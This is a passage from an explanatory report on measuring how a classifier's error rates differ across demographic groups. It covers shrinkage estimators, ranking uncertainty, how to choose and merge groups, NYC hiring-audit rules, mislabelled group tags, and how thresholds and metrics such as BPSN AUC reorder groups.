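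Khodak and colleagues tested SureMap on the same kind of hospital data and on a language model that guessed people's incomes from census records. SureMap was significantly more accurate than raw rates, structured regression and a version of the James–Stein estimator, and small groups gained the most. On speech recognition, it only matched the James–Stein version. Most of the benefit came from the common shift and the single-attribute effects. Adding effects for pairs of attributes made the estimates slightly worse.

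Many organisations may use the same model, and each may have only a few test items from a small group. A second version of SureMap combines their results. It can pull one organisation's rate for older Black women towards the rate for older Black women across all the organisations, rather than towards that organisation's own overall rate. The organisations need to share only their group rates, item counts and an estimate of the variance, so the test items stay private.

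In one experiment, the clients were 50 US states and territories that all used an income model trained on Californians. With a tenth of the data, joint estimation had half the error of raw rates for the typical client and did worse for only two clients. In another experiment, with 20 artificial clients of a speech recogniser, raw rates had 2 to 3.5 times the error of joint estimation for every client. Joint estimation with just two clients beat every method that used one client's data alone.

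Websites that share a moderation service seem well suited to this, though neither research team tested a content classifier. The sites would also have to agree on what counts as harmful, or their error rates would measure different things.

### One attribute at a time or all at once

Medical statisticians face the same choice when they ask whether a drug works equally well for all patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compares models that handle one attribute at a time, for example region and then age, with joint models that include all attributes at once. Both kinds of model shrink each subgroup's result towards the drug's overall effect.

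The simulations covered two kinds of trial in which the drug worked in general but did little or nothing for one subgroup. The first kind had 1,000 patients and 25 subgroups, and the second had 500 patients and 15 subgroups. The ranges in the table come from different assumptions about how much subgroups vary.

| | Raw estimates | One attribute at a time | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial: correct subgroup ranked worst | 51% | 63–67% | 65% |
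| First trial: 95% interval contained its true effect | 95% | 82–93% | 73–81% |
| Second trial: correct subgroup ranked worst | 70% | 77–79% | 89–90% |
| Second trial: 95% interval contained its true effect | 94% | 88–94% | 86–91% |

Shrinkage made it easier to find the subgroup that the drug did not help, but it also made the drug look more effective in that subgroup than it was. In the first trial, the joint models typically estimated that the drug cut that subgroup's risk by around a fifth, when it had no effect. Across all scenarios, including those without such a subgroup, shrinkage reduced the overall error by 8% to 43%.

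The joint models had the lower overall error in most comparisons, but they shrank the estimate for the exceptional subgroup more. In the second trial, one-attribute models that adjusted for the same other patient characteristics found the right subgroup 87% to 89% of the time, so most of the joint models' lead there came from that adjustment. The conditions were also easier than in many classifier tests, because the exceptional subgroup contained 30% of the patients in the first trial and about half in the second, and a single attribute defined every subgroup.

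With only two to five subgroups per attribute, the data cannot be used to estimate t precisely, so the analyst's assumptions matter more. Wolbers and colleagues show this with a lymphoma trial in which a new treatment reduced the rate of progression or death by 34% overall. Among low-risk patients, who had only 40 such events, the raw estimate was a 17% increase. The shrunken estimate ranged from an 11% to a 32% reduction, depending on the model and its assumptions.

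### When shrinkage hides a real disparity

Shrinkage treats a group as similar to the others until there is enough evidence that it differs, and a small group that really is different may never have enough data to show it.

Suppose the group with 20 items has a true false positive rate of 30%, three times the overall rate, and the evaluator still uses a t of three points. The group's measured rate will average 30%, which shrinkage reduces to 13.3%. To rank worse than the group with a shrunken estimate of 13.8%, it needs at least seven false positives, and it will have fewer than that in 61% of tests. With raw rates, it would rank worse than that group's 14% in 96% of tests. The interval around the shrunken estimate extends about 5.4 points in each direction, so it would reach 30% only if the classifier wrongly flagged all 20 items.

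Hull and Kolesár give a rule for when this happens. Shrinkage makes a group's estimate worse on average if its true rate is further from the overall rate than

t × √(2 + s²/t²)

When t is 3 points and s is 6.7 points, the limit is 7.9 points. For the group with 2,000 items, the limit is 4.3 points, but that group's estimate hardly changes anyway.

They also explain that shrinkage lowers the average estimation error across all groups but can leave large errors for a few unusual ones. A raw rate's expected error does not grow when a group is unusual. Someone who mainly cares about the worst-served group therefore has a reason to distrust shrinkage, even if it is more accurate overall.

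The formula also assumes that a group's size is unrelated to its true rate, which is doubtful for content classifiers. A group that is rare in the test set may also have been rare in the training data, and this may make the classifier worse at handling it. Similarly, among the middle schools that Hull and Kolesár studied, those with the least precise estimates also tended to have the worst results. If small groups really are worse off, pulling their estimates towards an average dominated by large groups hides the disparity that an evaluator should be looking for. Some estimates of t make this worse. The one that Herlihy and colleagues use weights groups by size, so a small group far from the rest barely raises it.

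Supporters' simplest reply is to print both the raw and the shrunken figures, as Wolbers and colleagues recommend for clinical trials. Khodak and colleagues warn that SureMap is biased towards less disparity and that its estimates need confidence intervals. A reader can see from a row such as "5 of 20 wrongly flagged (25%), shrunken estimate 12.5%" that the result was bad and that it is weak evidence. But in the example of the 30% group, a reader who sees both figures still cannot tell that the raw one is closer to the truth.

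Another reply is to shrink towards a better target. Suppose the classifier often mistakes reclaimed slurs for abuse, and the groups whose members use them have an average false positive rate of 22%. If the group with 20 items is one of these and has a measured rate of 30%, shrinking it towards 22% gives an estimate of about 23%, much closer to the truth than 13.3%. An evaluator can also shrink small groups towards the average for small groups. Both methods need a good predictor and enough similar groups to learn from. In the school data, a full set of predictors reduced the squared error by only 4.5%. The group's results from other clients could be a better target, since its error rate may be high on every site.

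The evaluator can also check whether the group fits the model. If t is three points and s is 6.7, a measured rate should typically be within √(9 + 45) ≈ 7.3 points of the overall rate. A rate of 25% is more than twice that far away. A group with a true rate of 30% would have a measured rate of 25% or more in 76% of tests, compared with only 4% for a group with a true rate of 10%. The check therefore catches most cases as extreme as this one, but with forty groups it would also flag one or two by chance. The right response is to collect more items from the flagged groups and, until then, to report their raw rates at least as prominently as the model's estimates.

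Finally, some models, including the joint models that Wolbers and colleagues tested, shrink small differences heavily and large ones only a little. In the first trial, joint models without this feature were slightly worse at finding the exceptional subgroup (62% against 65%), and their intervals excluded its true effect more often. But even with the feature, the intervals excluded the true effect in at least 19% of trials, when 5% would be normal.

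### Ranking shrunken estimates

Shrunken estimates are still uncertain, and sorting a table by them hides that uncertainty. In the example where the estimates are 12.5% for the group of 20 items and 13.8% for the group of 2,000, the typical errors are 2.7 and 0.7 percentage points. If the formula's assumptions hold, there is still about a 32% chance that the smaller group has the higher true rate. *Empirical Bayes methods for monitoring health care quality* (2020), which is about comparing hospitals, concludes that because of this uncertainty, ranking shrunken estimates is "not much better" than ranking raw ones.

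It suggests using expected ranks instead. *Ranking and Selection from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021) describes the calculation, which adds up the probabilities that one unit is above each of the others. Add a third group to the example, with a measured rate of 10% on 2,000 items. Counting from the worst, the expected ranks are:

| Items | Shrunken estimate | Expected rank |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 13.8% | 1.3 |
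| 20 | 12.5% | 1.9 |
| 2,000 | 10.0% | 2.8 |

The order is the same, but the fractions show that the first two places are uncertain. When the evidence is very weak, all the expected ranks move towards the middle, and a reader can see that there is no real ranking to report.

The ranking also depends on assumptions that are hard to check with only a few groups. *Prior Distributions for Ranking Problems* (2016) shows that a model that assumes normally distributed true values can rank a real outlier below many units whose differences from the average are clear but tiny. *Targeted Parameter Estimation for Robust Empirical Bayes Ranking* (2025) notes that sorting by p-values is more likely to put precisely measured units with modest effects near the top. Shrinkage reduces that problem but doesn't remove it, as Gelman and Price found with their county maps.

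Shrunken estimates are also unsuitable for calculating a max-min gap, because they understate how much groups differ, while raw rates exaggerate it. If the true spread is three points and each group has 100 items, raw rates typically have a spread of 4.2 points and shrunken ones 2.1. Hull and Kolesár found the same pattern in the elementary schools, where the estimated true spread was 0.109, the raw spread 0.121 and the shrunken spread 0.097. To report how much groups differ in a single figure, they recommend estimating the true spread directly.

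## Which groups to draw, merge or leave out

All three views take a list of groups as given, but the choice of groups can hide a gap or create one before any statistical method is applied. The evaluator has to decide which attributes matter, how finely to divide them, whether to cross them, and what to do with small groups and with items whose group is unknown.

### How teams choose

In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021) interviewed product managers and then ran workshops in which teams planned a subgroup report for their own product. Thirty-three people from ten teams at three technology companies took part, and seven of the teams completed the workshops. The teams' products included text prediction, chatbots and fraud detection, but no content classifiers.

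The teams came up with more groups than one evaluation could cover, so the researchers asked them how they would set priorities. Some participants wanted to start with the groups that would suffer most, but they could not measure this and would have had to guess. One suggested multiplying the harm by the share of users in the group, which favours large groups over smaller ones that may be worse off. Others would start where they already had data or where a problem was easy to fix. One team had quickly improved its product for speakers of British English, although they were not the people most in need of help. Participants also mentioned bad publicity and the needs of important customers and markets.

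Many participants wanted to consult the people affected, but their companies usually consulted only customers and users. Several teams considered testing on data from their own colleagues, which one participant said would cover only "people who type like us, talk like us". The same participant wanted the company to give every team a list of groups. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), based on 26 interviews in 23 countries, similarly concludes that developers need to agree on definitions of fairness with the people concerned and need formal processes for applying them.

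The workshops show what reasons people give when they plan an evaluation, but not how often each reason determines the choice of groups in practice. Still, a group may be missing from a table only because data about it was hard to get.

### Choosing attributes

An attribute belongs on the list if it could plausibly change how often the classifier errs, or if errors would hurt some groups more than others. Skin tone can directly affect the errors of an image classifier but not those of a text classifier, which can be affected by dialect and by the identity words in a comment.

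The harm also determines whose group to record. If the worry is that a site silences Black users, the evaluator needs to know the race of each post's author, not the race of the people the post mentions.

Some attributes that matter are hard to record. In 2023 New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) was writing rules for audits of hiring software. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, warned the department in a letter that disability, sexual orientation and religion are difficult to estimate from limited information, and that people may not feel comfortable disclosing them (DCWP, *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, 2023). The final rules require only sex, race and ethnicity. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 of the resulting audits and found that nearly all of them covered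 only the required categories.

### Merging and splitting

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 15% of all harmless comments. It wrongly flags 5 of 100 harmless comments about one small religious group and 25 of 100 about another. An evaluator who merges the two into "other religions" gets 30 of 200, or 15%, and reports that the classifier treats "other religions" like everyone else. Merging hides a 20-point gap between the two groups, which is about four standard errors and so unlikely to be due to chance.

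Now suppose that the true rate is 10% for every religion, and that the evaluator has 200 harmless comments about ten small religions, 20 for each. If the evaluator merged the ten into one group, its measured rate would be close to 10%. If the evaluator reported them separately, the lowest rate would on average be about 1% and the highest about 21%. The table would again have a 20-point gap, but this one would result from splitting the comments into such small groups.

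A merged group's error rate is a weighted average of the rates that go into it, so it lies between them. Merging groups can therefore narrow the measured max-min gap but never widen it, and the reverse is true of splitting. This gives a developer who wants a small gap a reason to merge groups and a critic who wants a large one a reason to split them.

It helps to check whether the groups inside a category differ by more than chance would explain. Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, checked this using 418,000 visits to a Boston emergency department. They studied scores that predict whether a patient will need a hospital bed, will soon die or need intensive care, or will return within 72 hours. The records sort patients into four broad racial groups and 26 finer ones, such as Chinese, Cape Verdean and Brazilian.

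Movva and colleagues made 12 comparisons, one for each combination of three outcomes and four performance measures. For each, they calculated how much performance varied across the four broad groups and, on average, across the finer groups inside a broad one. The variation inside the broad groups was larger in nine of the 12, and sometimes more than twice as large. Brazilian patients, for example, counted as white. They needed a hospital bed less often than white patients in general, and the model underestimated their risk, so it missed more of those who did need one and raised fewer false alarms.

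Small groups vary more by chance, which could have produced the same result. To check this, Movva and colleagues cut the broad groups down to the average size of the finer ones, and the same nine comparisons came out the same way. This does not completely remove the effect of chance, because groups below the average size add more noise than groups above it remove. But the researchers also tested each finer group against its broad group, with a Bonferroni correction. In 34 of the 48 combinations of outcome, measure and broad group, at least one finer group differed significantly.

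The data come from one Boston hospital, and the finer groups that matter there may not be the ones that matter elsewhere. For content classifiers, the study is mainly a reason to distrust a good result for a category as broad as "Asian" or "other religions".

### Crossing attributes

Crossing two attributes can reveal a gap that neither shows alone, as in the example where a classifier wrongly flagged posts about Black men and white women but no others. Crossing also multiplies the number of groups. For example, eight identities, two sexes and four age bands make 64. With 4,000 harmless items, each group averages about 62, so a 10% error rate has a standard error of 3.8 percentage points.

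New York's hiring rules require auditors to cross sex with race and ethnicity. They compare selection rates, not error rates, but small groups cause the same trouble. Each group gets an impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) includes an example with 2,571 invented applicants in 14 groups:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Impact ratio |
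|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 1.000 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 0.806 |
| Native American or Alaska Native men | 24 | 11 | 0.878 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 0.789 |

Native American women have the lowest ratio of all 14 groups, and the only one below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. If the software had selected one more of the 17 women, their ratio would have been 0.90, the fourth highest. In the table by race alone, the ratio for Native Americans is 0.85.

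An evaluator who can test only a few combinations of attributes should choose those where there is reason to expect high error rates. Gender Shades, for instance, gave anyone testing face-analysis software a reason to check its errors on darker-skinned women. The remaining combinations can go into an exploratory table.

### The 2% rule

DCWP's rules let an auditor leave out the impact ratio of any category with less than 2% of the data. The auditor must still publish the number of applicants in that category, its selection rate and a justification for the omission. A reader can then calculate the missing ratio with one division.

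In the example with 2,571 applicants, three of the 14 groups, including Native American women, each make up less than 2% of applicants. Without those three, the lowest ratio is 0.806, so no group is below 0.8.

There are good arguments for the rule. Seven selections out of 17 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 22% to 64%, so the group's ratio is very uncertain. If a small group happens to have the highest selection rate, it can also distort every other group's ratio, because that rate is the denominator for all of them. Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023), in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, note that the exclusion is consistent with long-standing federal guidelines on employee selection. Very small counts may also expose individuals, which is why Movva and colleagues left out diagnoses that occurred fewer than ten times in a group.

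The main weakness is that the cut-off is a share rather than a count. DCWP's other example has only 168 applicants, and 2% of that is about three people, so a group of four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men stays in. Three of the four scored above the median, level with the best group in the table. In an audit of a million applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 19,000, even though its rate would be very precise. The rule would also work badly for content classifiers. In the test set of 20,000 news comments described earlier, 2% is 400 comments, so an evaluator could drop the comments about white people, Muslims, Black people, gay or lesbian people and Jewish people.

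The rule also tends to exclude the same groups across audits. Gerchick and colleagues found that it often left Native Hawaiian and American Indian applicants without a ratio. One audit with 17 applicants from a group gives only a rough estimate of the group's selection rate, but pooling ten such audits would give 170 applicants and reduce the standard error from 12 percentage points to about 4. Researchers can pool audits only if auditors publish the counts, so the disclosure requirement matters more than the ratio.

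Under the rule, an auditor "may" exclude a small category, so the auditor could look at the ratios first, then keep a category with a favorable ratio and drop one of the same size with an unfavorable ratio. Setting a minimum number of items in advance, and applying it to the denominator of each rate, would prevent this. Shrinkage is another way to keep small groups in the table.

### Items whose group nobody knows

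"No group" differs from "unknown group." Most of those 20,000 news comments mention no identity, and they can form their own row. An item's group is unknown if the item belongs to one but the evaluator cannot tell which.

Unknowns are common in practice. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the hiring audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits the unknowns far outnumbered the rest. To see how much this could matter, they imagined that all the unknown applicants belonged to a single group. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* were successful, and there are *x* unknowns, its selection rate must lie between

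s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

DCWP's first example has 250 unknowns, so the rate for white men could be anywhere from 32% to 70%, and the rate for Native American women anywhere from 3% to 96%. Across the audits that gave the number of unknowns, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. Nobody expects all the unknowns to come from one group. When Gerchick and colleagues instead assumed that the unknowns were distributed like the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

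An evaluator of a classifier can narrow the range, because the classifier's verdicts are known even for items whose group is unknown. Suppose the classifier wrongly flagged 10 of 100 harmless comments about a group, and 8 of 40 harmless comments whose group is unknown. The group's error rate is highest, at 16.7% (18 of 108), if only the eight wrongly flagged comments belong to it, and lowest, at 7.6% (10 of 132), if only the other 32 do. The formula above would give a range of 7% to 36%.

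Dropping people whose group is unknown is safe only if they resemble the rest, and often they do not. In the Boston data, most Black patients did not give a more specific group, and they had more health problems than those who did. Movva and colleagues kept such patients as a separate group, which is simple and discards no data.

### When the group labels are wrong

Evaluators often have to guess which group a person belongs to. In the United States, a common method estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group, using how common their surname is in each group and the racial make-up of their neighbourhood. Analysts then either assign the person to a group if its probability passes a cut-off, or count the person partly in each group, in proportion to the probabilities.

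Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out how each approach distorts a gap in approval rates. In their examples, a rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. The analyst knows only where people live. The first two rows below are their cases, with the result of the weighted approach added, and the third reverses the second:

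| Who gets a loan | True gap (A minus B) | Gap with a cut-off | Gap with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the rich neighbourhood, nobody in the poor one | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| 70% of A and 80% of B in the rich neighbourhood, 20% of A and 30% of B in the poor one | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| 80% of A and 70% of B in the rich neighbourhood, 30% of A and 20% of B in the poor one | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

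The cut-off puts everyone in the rich neighbourhood into group A and everyone in the poor one into group B, so it measures the gap between neighbourhoods. The weights give the right answer if neighbours have the same chance of a loan whatever their race. If A does better than B within neighbourhoods, the weights understate the gap, and if B does better, they overstate it. When Chen and colleagues tried both methods on real mortgage applications, the weights tended to understate the gap. The cut-off generally exaggerated it, by an amount that depended heavily on where they set the cut-off.

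Approval rates do not depend on whether a decision was correct, but error rates do. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, extended the analysis to false positive and false negative rates. They found that the distortion depends on how the labelling mistakes line up with the classifier's mistakes. For the false negative rate of a group, it is

[ F(1 − W)e − W(1 − F)c ] / g

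F is the overall false negative rate, W is the group's measured rate, and g is the group's true share of the harmful items. The term e is how far the labels overstate the group's share of the items the classifier missed, and c is the same for the items it caught. A group's rate looks too high if the labelling method puts too many of the missed items into the group, and too low if it puts too many of the caught items there.

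Wastvedt and colleagues focus on race guessed from names and addresses, but their formula works for any labels, including tags based on a person's appearance. Suppose a classifier misses 100 of 1,000 abuse images, and 10% of both the missed and the caught images show Black children. The true false negative rate for Black children is then 10 of 100, or 10%. Poor lighting might both cause the classifier to miss images and make taggers more likely to record a child as Black. If taggers wrongly add ten of the missed images to the group and make no other mistakes, the measured rate is 20 of 110, or 18%. If they instead overlook five of the ten missed images that do show Black children, it is 5 of 95, or 5%. Without a check on the tags, an outsider cannot tell whether the measured rate is too high or too low.

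Mistakes in tagging which group an item belongs to usually shrink the measured gap between groups if they are unrelated to the classifier's errors, and the effect is largest for small groups. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 25% of 100 harmless items from a small group and 5% of 1,900 others, and taggers put a random 5% of each into the wrong category. The small group loses five items and gains 95 from the others, so its measured rate falls to about 15% and the gap shrinks by about half.

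An evaluator who does not know e and c can try a range of plausible values and report the resulting range of rates. Wastvedt and colleagues recommend this and combine it with resampling so that the range also covers sampling error.

### Letting software look for groups

Software can find groups that nobody thought to list. SliceLine, a tool from 2021, searches combinations of attributes and returns those with high error rates. Ten yes-or-no attributes, used one, two or three at a time, define 1,160 groups. If each group had 100 items and a true error rate of 10%, and the groups' results were independent, the worst group would show an error rate of roughly 20% by chance. Real groups overlap, which reduces this exaggeration but does not remove it.

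Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a check called JANUS. They tested it on a language model that answers questions, so their groups are types of question, not types of people. The auditor first fixes a list of yes-or-no properties and splits the data in two. In the first half, the auditor measures how much the error rate differs between items with and without each property, then makes decoys by shuffling a property's yes and no labels at random among the items. A decoy applies to as many items as the real property but has no connection with the errors, so any difference it shows is due to chance.

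The auditor uses the decoys to set how large a difference must be for a property to pass. Suppose the auditor has 41 properties and 100 decoys and tries a minimum of 25 points, which four properties and two decoys reach. Since 2% of the decoys passed, about 0.8 of the 41 properties should pass by chance, a fifth of the four that passed. Repantis and colleagues allow at most a tenth, so the auditor has to try a different minimum. Properties that pass go on to the second half of the data, where the difference must be in the same direction and at least ten points.

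In a test with a known difficulty, the model got 65% of questions wrong when they needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% when they did not. JANUS confirmed this pattern but found none it could confirm on two public sets of questions. In one of those sets, SliceLine had found a group with a 93% error rate, but that group was defined by three properties together, and JANUS did not test that exact combination. In a looser version of the check on the same set, one property seemed to change the error rate by 36 points in the first half of the data but by only 5 in the second.

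The decoys themselves add little. Standard tests that shuffle the errors and correct for multiple comparisons reached similar results, and the Benjamini–Hochberg version gave fewer false alarms. When Repantis and colleagues removed all real patterns from one set of questions, JANUS still confirmed a pattern 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 lowered JANUS's rate to 3.7%.

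JANUS also misses many real differences. With 115 to 160 questions, it confirmed a real 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. A difference had to be at least 36 points to have an 80% chance of being confirmed. In these simulations, half of the items had the property. Demographic groups are usually much smaller, so real gaps would be even harder to confirm. A group whose gap was not confirmed may well be worth testing again with more data.

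### A procedure for choosing groups

1. Write down the harm and who suffers it. This determines whether to record the group of the author, of the people mentioned or of the people depicted, and which items belong in the denominator.
2. List the attributes that could affect that harm, with a reason for each, and show the list to people from the groups concerned. Otherwise the easiest groups to measure are likely to come first.
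3. Record each attribute as finely as people are willing to report it. An evaluator can merge fine categories later but cannot split coarse ones.
4. Choose which attributes to cross, and give a reason for each combination. Every extra attribute divides the same items among more groups.
5. Count the harmful and harmless items in each group before running the classifier. The counts show which rates will be too imprecise, and they reveal nothing about the results, so it is safe to change the list at this point.
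6. Collect more items for groups that are too small. If that is impossible, merge a group only with others that the classifier is likely to treat in the same way, and print the separate counts below the merged row. Readers can then check whether the merger hid a gap, and other researchers can combine the counts with their own.
7. Fix the list, including any minimum size, so that nobody can redraw the groups to suit the results.
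8. Run the classifier and publish every row, including "none" and "unknown". Give the range that the unknown items allow for each group, because a small group's rate may depend almost entirely on them.
9. Ask people who cannot see the classifier's verdicts to recheck the group labels of some items it got wrong and some it got right. A difference in labelling mistakes between the two can create a gap or hide one.
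10. Search for further groups last, in one half of the data, and test what turns up on the other half. Call any group that fails this test unconfirmed, since the data may simply have been too few.

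## How the error measure, threshold and test data reorder the groups

Even when the list of groups is fixed and there are enough items that chance hardly matters, the ranking depends on which errors the evaluator counts, where the threshold is, which items are in the test set and who labelled them. People can therefore agree that a gap is real and still disagree about whether it shows that the classifier is unfair.

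### Differences and ratios

Suppose a classifier catches 98% of the harmful posts about group A and 96% of those about group B. The ratio of these recall rates is 0.98, which easily passes the four-fifths rule, but B's miss rate is twice A's (4% against 2%). The difference is two percentage points on either measure. Similarly, in OpenAI's figures for abuse images, recall for Black-tagged images was 0.68 times that of the best-served group, while the miss rate was four times as high (38.7% against 9.7%).

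If an evaluator compares every group with the same baseline, differences and ratios put the groups in the same order. With different baselines they can point to different groups. Here is an invented example of a site that operates in two languages:

| Harmless comments | Wrongly flagged, about Muslims | Wrongly flagged, about others | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In English | 6% | 2% | 4 points | 3.0 |
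| In German | 30% | 20% | 10 points | 1.5 |

Muslims fare worse in English when error rates are compared by ratio, but worse in German when they are compared by difference. The difference better shows how many extra comments disappear, which is 40 per 1,000 in English and 100 per 1,000 in German. The ratio better shows that the classifier has a problem specific to Muslims in English, whereas in German it does badly on everyone.

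Improvements can look like setbacks for the same reason. If an update lowers one group's error rate from 10% to 2% and another's from 20% to 6%, the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to four, but the ratio rises from 2 to 3. A report that prints both groups' rates lets readers calculate whichever comparison they need.

### Errors that rank the groups in opposite orders

A group can have the most false positives and the fewest false negatives. If the classifier gives higher scores to everything about one group, it will wrongly flag more of that group's harmless items and miss fewer of its harmful ones. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) found this pattern in software that reads chest X-rays. The software less often failed to recognize healthy patients in the same subgroups where it more often wrongly reported "no finding".

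Precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful, can give yet another order. Hall, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers*, use this formula to explain why:

precision = α × recall / (α × recall + (1 − α) × false positive rate)

Here α is the share of the group's items that are harmful. Borkan and colleagues report that 8% of all comments in the Civil Comments data are toxic, compared with 28% of those that mention gay or lesbian people. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% for both sets. Its precision is 58% for all comments and 86% for those that mention gay or lesbian people. Judged by precision, it seems to serve gay and lesbian people much better, although its recall and false positive rate are the same for both sets.

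An evaluator who requires equal precision across groups gets unequal error rates. If precision and recall are both 80% everywhere, the formula gives a false positive rate of 1.7% for all comments and about 8% for those about gay or lesbian people. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), which argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, describes a closely related conflict between equal false positive rates and calibration, which means that a given score implies the same probability in every group. The two conflict whenever the groups' underlying rates differ. The argument between ProPublica and Northpointe over COMPAS had the same source, and more data could not have resolved it because the two sides wanted different measures to be equal.

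### How moving the threshold reverses a ranking

Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 harmless comments about each of two groups:

| Score | Comments about group A | Comments about group B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 700 | 880 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 20 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 90 | 30 |
| Above 0.9 | 10 | 70 |

Group A might attract many heated but harmless arguments, which get middling scores. Group B might have a few reclaimed slurs, which the classifier is almost certain are abuse. The false positive rates at three thresholds are:

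| Threshold | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% | 12% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 7% |

A developer who tests only at a threshold of 0.7 would report no gap. But sites that use the same classifier set their own thresholds, and one that removes only comments scoring above 0.9 would wrongly remove seven times as many harmless comments about B as about A. A report should give the error rates at several thresholds, including those that sites use.

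### Measures that need no threshold

Borkan and colleagues wanted measures of bias in toxicity classifiers that did not depend on the choice of threshold. Their three AUCs, which Jigsaw used in its competition, compare the scores of toxic comments with those of harmless ones. A low BPSN AUC suggests false positives for a group, and a low BNSP AUC suggests false negatives.

None of the three measures compares toxic comments with other toxic comments, or harmless comments with other harmless ones, so they can miss a group whose scores are all slightly too high. Borkan and colleagues added the average equality gap to detect this. For toxic comments, it is the probability that a random comment mentioning the identity scores higher than a random comment that doesn't, minus 0.5. Zero means that neither kind tends to score higher, and 0.5 means that comments mentioning the identity always do. A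 second version makes the same comparison for harmless comments.

To see which measure detects what, they made up sets of scores with known problems:

| Problem with the group's scores | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Equality gap, toxic | Equality gap, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All slightly too high | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| All much too high | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
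| All much too low | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Toxic and harmless overlap | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| More spread out, no overlap | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

Subgroup AUC stays perfect when all the group's scores rise or fall together, because their order within the group does not change. In the first row all three AUCs look excellent, yet a site with a low threshold could wrongly flag many harmless comments about this group and few about other groups. None of the measures detects the problem in the last row.

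A measure that averages over thresholds also hides reversals. In the example with groups A and B, a random harmless comment about A would score higher than one about B roughly 58% of the time, if ties within a score band split evenly. Group A therefore looks worse off, which is wrong for a site with a threshold of 0.9.

Borkan and colleagues used the measures to compare two versions of Jigsaw's toxicity classifier on 77,000 simple sentences made from templates. For harmless sentences with the word "gay", the BPSN AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.84, but the equality gap only fell from 0.48 to 0.47. The newer version ranked these sentences above toxic ones less often, but still scored them higher than other harmless sentences about 97% of the time.

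The choice of test data mattered too. The newer version did better for most identities on real comments shorter than 100 characters, but its results changed much less on real comments of all lengths. Jigsaw had aimed its fix mainly at short comments, so testing only on those would have made the fix look more general than it was.

### Case studies with image classifiers

Hall and colleagues examined how much such choices matter for software that recognises objects in photographs. In their first case study, they tested whether CLIP, a model that matches images with text, recognised objects equally well in pictures of men and of women. One of their two image collections, Visual Genome, has 108,000 images. They kept the 364 objects and other concepts that had at least 50 images per group.

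Hall and colleagues started with a method from earlier research that compares groups by average precision. This is calculated by sorting the images by score and averaging the precision at each image that contains the object. Like precision, it depends on how common the object is. If dresses appear more often in pictures of women than of men, average precision for dresses will tend to be higher for women even if the model's error rates are the same. They therefore resampled the images so that each group had five without the object for every one with it. They also changed how they assigned images to groups, which they had to infer from words such as "woman" in the image labels.

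| Change to the evaluation | Effect on the measured gaps |
|---|---|
| Same ratio of images with and without the object | CLIP's lead on pictures of women shrank or vanished for umbrellas, dresses and hair |
| Same | The gap switched direction for earrings and helmets |
| Leaving out people who take up little of the picture | The gap in recall for "base" and the gap in false positives for "lace" grew |
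| Leaving out parent and child labels, which annotators often gave to animals | Gaps for some animals, such as bears, shrank |

Across all objects, the original method showed no significant gap in average precision, but the revised one showed that CLIP did better on pictures of men. The second collection, with 72 objects, gave a similar result.

Recall and false positive rates depended less on how common an object was, but more on how Hall and colleagues assigned the groups. They suspect the thresholds caused this. They had set a threshold for each object using a fifth of the images, so leaving out some images also changed the thresholds.

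In their second case study, Hall and colleagues compared two models on photographs from homes around the world. Many of the gaps between continents shrank when every continent had one image with the object for every four without it. For bookcases, this change also switched which model had the larger gap. One of the models had a larger gap for Africa when the researchers matched the photographs' labels to a list of about 1,000 categories rather than about 22,000.

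They recommend using recall and false positive rates, or else giving all groups the same share of positive examples. This is a good way to find out whether a model handles groups differently. But a moderator who wants to know how many of a site's removals are correct needs the precision at the site's real share of harmful posts, which a rebalanced test set does not show.

### When the labels are skewed

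By 2019, researchers had shown that toxicity classifiers score text too high when it contains identity words such as "gay". Sap, Card and colleagues studied dialect instead in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), and traced the problem to the people who label the data. Jigsaw's classifier gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%, and gave an equivalent in African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday", a score of 95%.

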